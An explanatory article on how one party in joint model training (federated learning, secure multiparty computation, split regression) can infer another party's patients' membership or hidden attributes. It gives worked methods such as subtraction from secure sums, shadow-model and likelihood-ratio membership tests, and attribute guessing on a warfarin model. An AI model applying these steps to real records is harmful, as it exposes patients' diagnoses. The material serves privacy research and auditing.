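# What a participant in joint model training can infer about the other parties' data

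## What does a participant know that an outsider does not?

In joint training, several parties train one model on all their data without showing each other their records. Hospitals have reason to do this when none of them has enough patients with a given condition, and drug companies when each wants to learn from chemical libraries that the others keep secret. Privacy law or commercial rivalry often prevents them from putting all the data in one place.

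When training ends, each party that contributed data (a participant) has the finished model, or at least the right to query it, and still has its own records. It can use both to try to infer things about the other parties' data. It may guess whether a particular patient was in another hospital's records (membership inference), or guess a value it does not know in that patient's record (attribute inference). An outsider can try the same guesses against any model open to the public, but a participant starts with more information.

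### Three ways to train together

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, want a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay. The example comes from Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko's *Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2020).

Under secure multiparty computation, the hospitals in effect pool their records in a form that nobody can read. One common technique splits every number into random-looking pieces and gives the pieces to different computers, which do the training arithmetic on them. Only the final model is readable. The usual definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary run in which a trusted third party takes both sets of records, trains the model privately and hands it over. A protocol counts as secure if a dishonest hospital can do no more harm in the real run than in the imaginary one.

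In federated learning, each hospital keeps its own records. A server sends the current model to both hospitals, each hospital works out from its own patients how the parameters should change, and the server combines the two updates and sends out the new model. In one version, the hospitals send an update after every small batch of patients. In another, they train for a while on all their patients and return a whole model, and the server averages the two models, giving more weight to the hospital with more patients. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025) credits federated learning with mitigating privacy risks because raw data stay at their source, but the updates still depend on those data. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that a participant with a single partner sees that partner's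 update, whereas a participant with several partners sees only the sum of their updates. Secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, therefore gives little protection when only two hospitals take part.

In both of these arrangements, the hospitals usually hold the same kind of information about different patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same patients. A might have the diagnoses and lengths of stay, and B the laboratory results. They have to match their patients before they can train, normally through a shared identifier. Unless the matching procedure itself hides the overlap, both hospitals then know exactly who is in the training data. A still has to guess the values in B's columns.

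When training ends, a hospital may hold the model's parameters or only have access to a query service, which takes in a patient's details and returns a prediction. In federated learning it normally has the parameters, since it received them in every round. Secure multiparty computation allows either arrangement, because the model can stay encrypted on a server and answer queries from there. In vertical federated learning each hospital often keeps only the part of the model that reads its own columns, so every prediction needs both hospitals. Parameters are more useful to an attacker than a query service, because the attacker can run the model unobserved as often as it likes.

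### What the attacker wants to find out

| Attack | What the attacker has beforehand | What it hopes to have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A patient's complete record | Whether that record was in the training data |
| Attribute inference | A patient's record with one value missing | The missing value |
| Reconstruction | No particular record | Whole training records, or close copies |

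Membership inference is harmful when the dataset is itself sensitive, even though the attacker already has the record. Melis and colleagues note that if every patient in the training data had a certain disease, learning that someone's record was there amounts to learning their diagnosis.

Statisticians worried about attribute inference, which they called "attribute disclosure", well before anyone attacked neural networks. Such inferences are rarely certain. In *Secure Regression on Distributed Databases* (2004), Karr, Lin and colleagues give the example of AIDS status, which an intruder can infer with high certainty from a patient's prescriptions and with less certainty from the name of a doctor known to specialise in the disease.

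A participant can also infer facts about another party's dataset as a whole. Zhang and colleagues show that one hospital can learn from the joint model whether the other has more female than male patients, even when sex has almost no correlation with length of stay. This kind of inference exposes the hospital more than any patient, and it differs from the guesses about single records discussed here.

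Researchers score a membership attack by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. An attack that guesses at random has equal rates. Suppose A has 10,000 candidate patients, of whom 1,000 were in B's data. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 600 members and 900 non-members, so most of the people it flags are not members. An attack with rates of 5% and 0.1% flags only 50 members and 9 non-members, so A could rely on most of its results. The second attack may well be more dangerous to the people it identifies, even though it finds fewer members. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes the trade-off between the two rates as one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. The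 AUC can hide the difference between these two attacks. For attribute inference, the simplest score is the share of missing values guessed correctly, but that share means little without knowing how often a sensible guess would have been right anyway.

### Hidden inputs, revealing output

Even if the cryptography is sound, the result of a joint computation can reveal something about the hospitals' data. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) distinguishes between how to compute a result without revealing anything else and whether the result is safe to reveal. Secure multiparty computation solves only the first problem. In the paper's example, two parties with equally many numbers compute the median of their combined set. If one party sees that the median is below all of its own numbers, it learns that every number the other party holds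 is smaller than all of its own, even though the protocol worked correctly.

A secure sum is a starker example. Suppose A had 412 readmissions last year and B had 305, and they want only the total. A picks a large random number, 7,841, adds its own figure and sends 8,253 to B, which cannot work out A's figure from it. B adds 305 and returns 8,558. A subtracts the random number and announces the total, 717. Neither hospital saw the other's figure during the exchange, but each can now calculate it exactly by subtracting its own from the total.

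If a hospital C with 188 readmissions joins, the total becomes 905. A can still subtract its own number, but that leaves 493, the sum for B and C together, and any split of 493 fits what A knows. But if either B or C tells A its number, A can work out the other's. In a longer chain, the hospitals on either side of a third can work out its number by comparing what one sent to it with what the other received from it.

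Statisticians working on regression across separate databases encountered this problem early. Karr and colleagues assume more than two parties. *Privacy-Preserving Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Distributed Data* (Lin and Karr, 2009) gives the reason in a footnote: secure summation does not protect information when there are only two agencies.

In regression, too, a party can learn a lot by subtracting its own contribution from the joint result. In one widely used method, each party adds up certain products of its own columns, the parties combine these tables of totals by secure summation, and everyone computes the regression from the combined table. Karr, Lin and colleagues (2005), in *Secure Statistical Analysis of Distributed Databases*, try this on 506 towns around Boston, divided among three imaginary agencies, with house values as the outcome. They stress that agency 2 can see that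 its own regression differs from the joint one but cannot tell that agency 1 is the main cause. However, agency 2 can subtract its own totals from the combined ones. Using the paper's published figures, it would find that the other two agencies hold 324 towns between them, with an average crime rate of about 5.4, against 0.5 in its own towns, and an average house value of about $20,700, against $25,800. It could also compute the regression that the other two would have got without it. With only one partner, it would learn all of this about that partner alone.

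These tables contain more than the parties need, and a more careful protocol releases only the regression coefficients. In *Secure Multiple Linear Regression Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, Hall, Fienberg and Nardi (2011) find that when the parties hold different patients, an enormous variety of datasets for B would fit A's data and the joint coefficients, so A cannot solve for B's records. But an attacker does not need to recover the whole dataset. A may still find the joint coefficients much more likely if B's data includes a certain patient than if it does not.

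Hall and colleagues concede that in the extreme case, where B holds a single record and A holds many, A can fit the regression on its own data, compare it with the joint one, and learn something about B's record from the difference. *Secure, Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Distributed Databases* (2005), by Karr, Fulp and colleagues, gives a less extreme example, in which four imaginary drug companies hold 499, 572, 16 and 231 compounds. The regression on all four databases is close to the one without the third company, but not identical. If the three larger companies shared what they knew, they would know that the entire difference came from the third company's 16 compounds.

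Where the parties hold different columns about the same patients, coefficients alone can be enough for an exact answer. Take the case in which A holds a table X of several columns and the outcome, and B contributes just one column, m. Let b be the coefficients that A gets by itself, b′ the ones that the joint regression assigns to A's columns, and c the coefficient on B's column. Provided that c is not zero, the algebra in Hall and colleagues' appendix gives

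Xᵀm = XᵀX(b − b′)/c

and A knows everything on the right-hand side. The left-hand side is the sum of products of B's column with each of A's. If one of A's columns is a yes-or-no flag for diabetes, A learns the total of B's value over all diabetic patients. If only one patient carries the flag, that total is the patient's value. With two or more columns from B the equation no longer has a single solution, so this is a special case, but nobody had to break any encryption to get there.

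None of these protocols was designed to protect patients from such inferences. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Secure Statistical Analysis of Distributed Data* (2014), a review for the US education statistics agency, states that the methods exist to protect distrustful database owners from one another, and that nobody had studied whether they also protect individual records. It adds that in a regression on data whose columns are split among the parties, the party holding the outcome may have promised confidentiality to the people concerned, yet every other party gets possibly rather good predictions of that outcome. Lin and Karr add that a party cannot know that an analysis reveals too much about its data until everyone has the results.

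Differential privacy applies to the output instead. It guarantees that whatever the parties release would have been almost as likely if any one record had been missing. A stronger version extends this guarantee to any one party's whole contribution.

### What the participant brings to the attack

A trained model depends on its data in a much more complicated way than a sum does, so a participant cannot simply subtract its own patients' contribution. It has to estimate, whereas the agency in Boston could calculate. To make that estimate, the participant can use several things that an outsider would have to guess or do without.

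- It has records that it knows went into the training, namely its own. They show how the joint model behaves on patients it has seen.
- It has records that it knows it held back. As long as no partner also submitted them, they show how the model behaves on patients it has not seen, and the contrast between the two groups is the raw material of a membership test.
- It has data of a similar kind. A hospital's patients resemble another hospital's patients, with the same codes and the same units, much more than anything an outsider is likely to find in public. The resemblance has limits: a children's hospital that calibrates its test on its own patients may misjudge a partner that treats mostly the elderly.
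- It knows the training recipe. The parties have to agree on the type of model, the columns and the settings, and each may want to inspect the code. A participant can therefore train imitations of the joint model, known as shadow models, on data it controls. For their inference about whole datasets, Zhang and colleagues needed 100 shadow models and fewer than 1,000 queries.
- It can account for its own share. An outsider who imitates the joint model must invent all of its training data. A participant puts its real records into every imitation and has to invent only the partner's part, as the attacker in that study does.
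- It has a say in what goes in. It may leave out some of its patients, include others, or go further and invent some, which is poisoning.

In vertical federated learning it also has part of every target's record to begin with, and that is just what attribute inference calls for.

How useful this knowledge is depends on the relative sizes of the parties. A hospital that supplied nine tenths of the data can closely imitate most of the joint model, and few of the training records are unknown to it. A small hospital has far less of the training data to work from. But a small party may also gain the most from the collaboration. Among the drug companies, for example, the one with 16 compounds could not have fitted a regression with 91 coefficients by itself.

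### Curious participants and cheating ones

Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious participant, one that follows the agreed procedure and submits its true data, but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn what it can. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a hospital that alters its data may end up with a worse model, and will damage the partnership if its partner finds out.

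The worry about spoiling one's own model is a weaker deterrent for simple statistics. Karr and colleagues work through a regression in which one owner submits zeros or invented totals in place of its real ones. When the combined totals come back, the cheat subtracts its false contribution, adds the true one and gets the correct regression. The others get a wrong one and, unless the false figures were absurd, don't know it. So each owner gains by cheating if the rest are honest. The cheat has to be able to correct for its false figures afterwards, which is easy with shared totals and much harder when the parties release only the coefficients. It would be harder still with a neural network, so the worry has more force there.

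Some cryptographic protocols withstand participants that break the rules, and can force hospital B to carry out every step as agreed. But they provide no general way to check whether the patients in the hospital's data exist.

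## How does a participant test whether a record was in another party's data?

Hospital A has a patient's complete record and the finished joint model, and wants to know whether hospital B included that record in the training data. It has to choose between two hypotheses: the hospitals trained the model without the record, or with it.

A cannot tell from the model with certainty whether B's data included the patient's record, because training involves chance. Even without this patient, the model would have come out slightly differently if B had treated other people that year, or if the training program had started from different random numbers. Both hypotheses, that the record was included and that it wasn't, therefore allow a range of models, and the two ranges overlap. A's best test is to calculate how likely its model is under each hypothesis and divide one likelihood by the other. Neyman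 and Pearson proved in 1933 that no other test detects more true cases at the same false-positive rate. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) applies this result to membership inference. For most models nobody can calculate the two likelihoods exactly, so practical attacks approximate them.

### A list of averages

The calculation is easiest when the "model" is just a list of averages. Geneticists looking for the causes of a disease, for example, compare how common many genetic variants are among patients and among healthy people. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that a long list of these frequencies can reveal who is in the group. Geneticists used to publish the frequencies freely, because a single frequency in a group of a thousand people seems to reveal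 nothing about any one of them.

Homer and colleagues' test uses a person's genotype and the frequencies of genetic variants in the pool and in a reference group of similar ancestry. For each variant, it measures whether the person is closer to the pool or to the reference group. Suppose a variant's frequency is 30% in the reference group and 32% in the pool. A person with two copies of the variant counts as 100%, which is 70 points from the reference group and 68 from the pool, so the variant counts 2 points towards membership. For a person without the variant, it counts 2 points against. One variant is very weak evidence, but the test adds up hundreds of thousands. They mixed DNA from known people and identified everyone in the mixtures of more than 40 people, with no false positives, even where a person had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and the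 Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, then restricted access to pooled variant frequencies.

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how powerful such a test can be. Take averages over n records with d independent attributes each, and assume that the attacker knows the population averages exactly. Adding a record pulls each average towards that record's value, by 1/n of the distance between the value and the population average. But the averages also vary by about 1/√n of the spread among individuals, depending on who else is in the pool. On a typical attribute the pull is therefore only 1/√n as large as the random variation, or about 3% for 1,000 records. Over d attributes the pulls add up in proportion to d, while the random variations partly cancel and grow only with √d. The total score of a member therefore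 lies, on average, about

√d × 1/√n = √(d/n)

standard deviations above the score of a non-member.

With 1,000 records and 10,000 attributes, the gap is √10, or about 3.2 standard deviations. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker must set the cutoff 3.1 standard deviations above the average non-member. The average member is just above this cutoff, so the test catches about 53% of members.

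Not all members are equally exposed. Azize and Basu give the formula

true-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + √m)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and m is the record's squared distance from the population average, with each attribute measured in units of its own spread, divided by n. Across all records m averages d/n, which is 10 here. If a record has twice that value, the test catches it 92% of the time. If it has half, the figure is 20%. Patients with unusual records are easier to find.

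Anyone could run the test described so far, but a participant can run a stronger one. Suppose hospital A supplied 500 of the 1,000 records. It can multiply the joint averages by 1,000 to get totals, subtract its own totals, and divide by 500 to get B's exact averages. With n now 500, the gap grows to √20, or about 4.5, and the test catches about 92% of B's patients at the same false-positive rate.

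This assumes that A still knows the population averages. Visscher and Hill show that if the attacker has to estimate them from a reference group of N* people, the ratio d/n is multiplied by N*/(n + N*). If A has only its own 500 records, the factor is one half, the gap falls back to 3.2, and subtracting no longer gives an advantage. With 5,000 records of its own, of which it submitted only 500, A could estimate the averages well enough to catch about 88%.

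### Low error as a sign of membership

A trained model usually provides no totals to subtract from, but A can measure how well it predicts the patient's outcome. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small on the training records, so models tend to do better on those records than on new ones, which is known as overfitting. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) studied the simplest attack that uses this difference, which classifies a record as a member of the training data if its loss is low.

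Overfitting determines how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 95% of its training patients and 80% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that every correctly diagnosed patient was in the training data has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 80%. The 15-point difference equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training patients and on new ones.

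For a model that predicts a number, the attacker can choose a cutoff and guess that any record with a smaller error was in the training data. Suppose the errors in predicted length of stay follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of one day for training patients (members) and two days for others. The best cutoff under Yeom and colleagues' formula is 1.36 days, which identifies 83% of members but also flags 50% of non-members. A stricter cutoff hardly helps, because even an error of zero is only twice as likely for a member as for a non-member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would identify 0.2% of members.

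Yeom and colleagues also show that overfitting is sufficient for a leak but not necessary. They altered a training program so that the model performed almost normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with a secret key could tell which records were in its training data. This matters to partners that accept one another's training code without reading it.

The loss threshold's main weakness is that it treats all records alike. An easy record has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a hard one may have a high loss even if it was. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Models trained with one picture of a ship recognized it with 99.99% to 100% confidence, and models trained without it did so with 99.98% to 100% confidence. On this collection, a single cutoff for all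 pictures caught 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

### Learning from imitations

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that trains a classifier to distinguish members from non-members using a model's outputs. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models in the same way as the target. Since the attacker chose their training data, it knows which records were members of each. It runs members and non-members through the shadow models and labels the outputs "in" or "out". It then trains the classifier, called the attack model, on these labelled outputs and applies it to the target model's output for the record in question. The attack model uses the probabilities for all possible classes, so it can detect patterns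 that a single loss value doesn't show. The attacker trains a separate attack model for each class because models respond differently to different classes.

One attack targeted models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Without knowing what kind of model the services used, the attackers achieved a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. On hospital discharge records from Texas, it was above 70%. These figures can be misleading. When *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) repeated the attack on similar shopping data, the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by close to 50 percentage points, but only about 67% of the flagged records were members.

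### A separate test for each record

Shokri's attack model still applies one rule to all records of a class. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks from First Principles* (2022), makes a separate test for each record. Tramèr and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it.
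2. It measures the loss of every shadow model on that record and converts it to a scale on which the values roughly follow a normal distribution. This is the log-odds scale, on which 99.98% and 99.99% confidence are as far apart as 67% and 80%.
3. It fits one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of the rest.
4. It measures the score of the real model and divides the height of the "with" curve at that point by the height of the "without" curve.

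Suppose that for some patient the shadow models trained without the record have an average score of 2, and those trained with it an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The joint model's score is 4.5. That is 0.5 standard deviations from the "with" average and 2.5 from the "without" average, so the ratio is

exp(−0.5²/2) ÷ exp(−2.5²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

A score of 4.5 is about 20 times as likely if the hospitals trained the model with the record.

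Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack with 128 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 7% of members among randomly chosen pictures. That share was 73% for the most exposed 5% of pictures and only 0.1%, no better than chance, for the least exposed 5%. The most exposed pictures tended to be unusual, such as a bird that CIFAR-10's makers had labelled as a cat. This agrees with Azize and Basu's result for averages.

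Training 128 shadow models to imitate a large model takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work tries to avoid this. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) reduces the compute by sharing shadow models. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) mentions another approach, quantile regression, in which the attacker fits a model that predicts, from a record's contents, the threshold above which the record's score would be unusual for a non-member.

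For regression, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) replaces the shadow models with a formula. With n records and p parameters, training on a record multiplies its squared error by about

((n − p)/(n − p + h))²

where h measures how unusual the record's inputs are. If n − p is 950, a record with an h of 50 has its squared error reduced by about 10%, and one with an h of 500 by about 57%. An attacker can therefore tell in advance which records are worth testing.

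Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, attack fine-tuned language models, meaning models trained further on a private collection of texts. They need only one reference model, the public model from before the fine-tuning. Averaging the improvement in loss over a whole text works poorly because the largest improvements are on technical terms that occur throughout the collection, in both members and non-members. Chen and colleagues instead slide short windows along the text and count those in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Across eleven datasets, this caught 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 5.2% for the best earlier attack. Hospitals that jointly fine-tune a public model on their clinical notes would all have the reference model already.

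### The participant's version

Shokri and colleagues assume that the shadow models share no training data with the target model, which they note is the worst case for the attacker. A participant avoids this case by including the records it submitted in every shadow model's training data.

Hospital A then fills B's share with similar records, such as those of patients it held back, and draws a new selection for each shadow model. It adds the record of the patient in question to B's share in half of the models. The shadow models then differ from the joint model only in B's part, so the "with" and "without" curves represent the two cases A must distinguish, which are that B's data included the patient or that it did not.

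Tramèr and colleagues tried this with two parties that each held 12,500 CIFAR-10 pictures. An attacker that had not tampered with its own data identified 9% of the other party's pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It identified half of them only at a false-positive rate of 24%.

A can also check its cutoff on the real model by using the share of its held-back patients that the test flags to estimate the false-positive rate. Estimating a low rate takes many patients. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand held-back patients yield one false alarm on average, so A could hardly tell 0.1% from 0.3%. A can test the patients it submitted as well, to see how many members the attack detects, but for each of them it needs some shadow models trained without that patient. If A cannot train shadow models at all, it can still use the held-back patients to set a simple loss threshold.

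Haghifam and colleagues observe that existing attacks use about as many reference records as the target has training records, mainly to set the cutoff. They find that the best possible attack can need more. For averages released with random noise, an attacker that has to learn from its own records how the attributes vary together can need on the order of n + n²ρ² of them, where n is the number of training records and ρ is the size of the noise relative to the spread among individuals. For 1,000 training records and a ρ of 0.1, this comes to about 11,000. An attacker with that much data might succeed where existing attacks fail, so their failure is weak evidence that a model is safe. A large hospital is one of the possible attackers most likely to have enough data.

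### When the partners' patients differ

The test relies on A's patients resembling B's. Suppose A treats mostly adults and B mostly children, and A wants to test whether a child's record was in B's data. The joint model is trained on many more children than A's shadow models are, so it predicts children better, including those whose records neither hospital submitted. A could therefore mistake the effect of B treating many children for evidence that B submitted this child's record. In the earlier example, A would set the cutoff at a score of 5.1 for a 0.1% false-positive rate. If the average score for non-members is actually 3 and not 2, that cutoff's false-positive rate is 1.8%.

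A mismatch can also make the test miss members. If the joint model does worse on a group of patients than A's shadow models do, for example because B records their symptoms differently, members in that group score too low to be detected.

Geneticists have measured how large such errors can be for lists of averages. In *Needles in the Haystack*, Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009) applied Homer's test to 2,287 women from a breast cancer study. They formed two pools of more than a thousand women each and left out 200. The cutoff they used should have flagged 5% of those 200, but it flagged 69%. One reason was that neighbouring variants tend to occur together, which made the scores vary much more than the test assumes. Another was that small differences between the groups add up over nearly half a million variants. When they set the cutoff using another group of Americans of European descent,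 the test still misjudged half of the 200. Visscher and Hill find that a badly matched reference group biases the result towards "in".

Calibrating on held-back patients reduces these errors only for candidates who resemble those patients, and the people A most wants to test, those who may have gone to B, may not resemble them.

### From a score to a probability

A likelihood ratio of 20 does not mean that the patient was a member with 95% probability. That also depends on how likely membership was to begin with:

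odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

If A initially thought the patient was as likely as not to be in B's data, the odds go from 1:1 to 20:1, a probability of 95%. If only one in a hundred such patients was in B's data, the odds go from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%.

The starting probability is low if A tests everyone in town and high if A itself referred the patient to B for the disease in question. A participant often has such background knowledge, which can improve the result as much as a better attack would. Without it, even a sensitive test may be of little use. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, the best version of Homer's test caught 96.3% of members but wrongly flagged 21% of non-members. To be 90% sure that a flagged person was a member, the attacker would have had to be 66% sure before the test.

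The same rule explains why attackers care more about low false-positive rates than about average accuracy. For a flagged record, the likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10, even if the attack catches every member. A flag could then raise A's starting probability of 1% to at most about 9%. To be 90% sure, A needs a ratio of almost 900, which requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1% or lower.

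An attack's accuracy does not show how often the records it flags are actually members. If half of the candidates are members, an attack that flags 10% of the members and no non-members has an accuracy of 55%. An attack that flags 55% of the members and 45% of the non-members has the same accuracy.

The AUC can be just as misleading in practice. In *FedMIA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues compared attacks by a federated learning server, which sees each party's updates separately. The results below are for a set of skin disease photographs. The last column applies the odds rule when 1% of the candidates are members.

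| Attack | AUC | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-Series | 0.94 | 22.8% | 70% |
| FedMIA-I | 0.91 | 48.2% | 83% |
| Grad-Diff | 0.89 | 5.6% | 36% |
| FedMIA-II | 0.87 | 62.3% | 86% |

Of the four attacks, the one with the lowest AUC is the most useful for identifying individuals. Grad-Diff has a slightly higher AUC but identifies less than a tenth as many members.

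### Whose record is it?

The attacks described so far give evidence that a record was somewhere in the joint training data. In his contribution to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the statistician Bruce Weir suggests that in genetics the question should have three possible answers: the person is in the pool, in the reference group or in neither. Similarly, when two parties, A and B, train a model together, a record can be in A's data, in B's data or in neither. A knows its own records, so if a record was in the training data and A did not submit it, B did.

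This inference is only as reliable as the membership test, and it assumes that nothing else went into the model. If the hospitals started from a model that someone else had trained, the record may have been in that model's training data. B may also have submitted a very similar record instead. Homer and colleagues found that relatives of people in a two-person mixture scored about midway between members and non-members, high enough to cause false positives. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked with a picture that only resembled the target, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by a factor of less than 1.6. So A does not need an exact copy of the record, but it cannot be sure that B had this record rather than, say, one from the same patient's earlier stay.

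If both hospitals treated the patient, A has to compare training with one copy of the record and training with two. For averages, the test doesn't change, since A subtracts its own copy. For a trained model, A puts its own copy into all the shadow models and a second copy into half of them. The second copy is likely to change a model less than the first, because the model has already fitted the record.

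If a third hospital, C, takes part, A can no longer identify a record's source just by ruling itself out. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of non-member for a given party: records that nobody in the partnership holds, and records that another party holds. Since the joint model learns from both parties' records, another party's records look much like the given party's own, especially if all the parties have similar data. Suppose A is 95% sure that a record it doesn't hold was in the training data, and B supplied 4,000 records and C 1,000. If A knows nothing else, it should assign a 76% probability that the record came from B and a 19% probability that it came from C.

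Other information can reveal whether the record came from B or C. For example, the patient may live next door to C, or A may be able to compare models from before and after one of the partners left. In federated learning, the server may have seen each party's updates separately. C can also tell A which records it submitted. A can then attribute every other member to B, and B cannot prevent this.

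## How does a participant guess an unknown value in another party's record?

Suppose a patient moves from hospital B to hospital A, and the transfer letter gives almost everything in B's record, including the age, diagnoses, treatments and length of stay, but not the result of an HIV test. The two hospitals record the same attributes and have trained a joint model that predicts length of stay. A can run the model once with the test result set to "positive" and once with it set to "negative", then guess the value whose prediction is closer to the patient's actual length of stay.

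This only works if A knows the outcome, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the predictions with. The missing value must also affect the prediction. If the model doesn't use HIV status, it predicts the same number of days for both versions of the record, and A learns nothing.

### Trying every value

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, carried out this attack on a model that predicts how much warfarin a patient needs. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the right dose depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The model was a linear regression on 2,644 patients, from a collection to which 21 sites in nine countries had contributed. The attacker knows a patient's dose and some other details and wants to know the genotype. For each possible genotype t, the attacker calculates

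score(t) = Pr(t) × Pr(actual dose, given the dose that the model predicts with t)

and guesses the genotype with the highest score. The first factor, the prior, is the share of people who have that genotype. The second comes from the model's usual margin of error, which researchers often publish with a regression.

Suppose a patient takes 28 mg a week, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The model predicts 44, 36 and 28 mg for the VKORC1 genotypes G/G, A/G and A/A, which occur in 40%, 40% and 20% of people. An error of 8 mg is 0.61 times as likely as no error, and an error of 16 mg is 0.14 times as likely. Multiplying these likelihoods by the genotype frequencies gives scores of about 0.05 for G/G, 0.24 for A/G and 0.20 for A/A. The attacker guesses A/G because A/A, though it fits the dose perfectly, is rarer.

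If other values are missing too, the attacker runs the model on every combination of them, weights each result by how common its values are, and adds up the results for each genotype.

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype would be right for 36% of the patients. The attack was right for up to 58%, about 5 percentage points less than a regression that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the genotype. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common combination is right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the regression beat that. The attack on VKORC1 was only 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of its success came from a general link between gene and dose.

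According to Yeom and colleagues, training records should be more exposed than other people's records only when the model overfits and the unknown attribute influences its predictions, but not too strongly. If the influence is overwhelming, the outcome reveals the attribute's value for everyone, whether or not their records were in the training data.

### Using the model's confidence

Many models predict a class, such as "readmitted" or "not readmitted", and give a confidence score for each possible class. An attacker can use these scores in several ways.

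Yeom and colleagues use a membership test to infer an unknown attribute. The attacker completes the record with each candidate value, runs the test on each version, and chooses the most common value among those that pass. The reasoning is that only the version with the true value was in the training data.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, drop the membership test and use the confidence itself. In their simplest rule, the attacker chooses the value with which the model is most confident in the known outcome. A better rule also takes into account how likely each value was to begin with:

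score(t) = Pr(t, given the known values) × the model's confidence in the known outcome with t

Suppose A wants to know whether a patient has diabetes. 30% of A's own patients with otherwise similar records have it, so the prior is 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no". B readmitted the patient. The model gives readmission a probability of 0.9 with "yes" in the record and 0.6 with "no". The scores are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for "yes" and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for "no", so A's guess stays "no".

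If the model's probabilities are accurate, this calculation is the odds rule from membership inference, with the ratio of the two confidences as the likelihood ratio. A has still learned something, because the odds of diabetes go from 3:7 to 4.5:7, which raises the probability from 30% to 39%. The guess would change only if the confidence with "yes" were more than 7/3 times the confidence with "no". For example, if the confidence with "yes" is 0.9, the confidence with "no" would have to be below 0.39.

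The other rules can give a different answer for the same patient. The table assumes that a record passes the membership test if the model's confidence is above 0.8, and that the model is right about 80% of the patients it predicts will be readmitted.

| Rule | How the attacker scores a value | "Yes" | "No" | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson and colleagues | Prior × how often the predicted class is followed by the known outcome | 0.24 | 0.56 | No |
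| Yeom and colleagues | Prior if the record passes the membership test, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Yes |
| Confidence alone | Confidence in the known outcome | 0.90 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Prior × confidence | Prior × confidence in the known outcome | 0.27 | 0.42 | No |

Fredrikson and colleagues' rule uses only the predicted class here. Since the model predicts readmission with either value, the prior decides.

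*Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, by Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, proposes another rule that doesn't use a prior. Jayaraman and Evans describe it in three cases. If only one value makes the model predict the known outcome, the attacker chooses that value. If every value does, the attacker chooses the one that gives the highest confidence. If none does, the attacker chooses the one with which the model is least confident in its wrong prediction.

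Jayaraman and Evans compared these rules on two models, each trained on 50,000 records. One predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year, and the other predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient in a Texas hospital had. When the attacker tried to infer race from the census model, the two rules that use confidence without a prior were right for 6% of people. Always naming the most common race would have been right for 78%. The rule that multiplies the prior by the confidence was right for 83%, though an attacker could have achieved nearly all of that accuracy without the model. For ethnicity in the hospital data, this combined rule was right for 74% of patients, compared with 72% for always naming the more common value.

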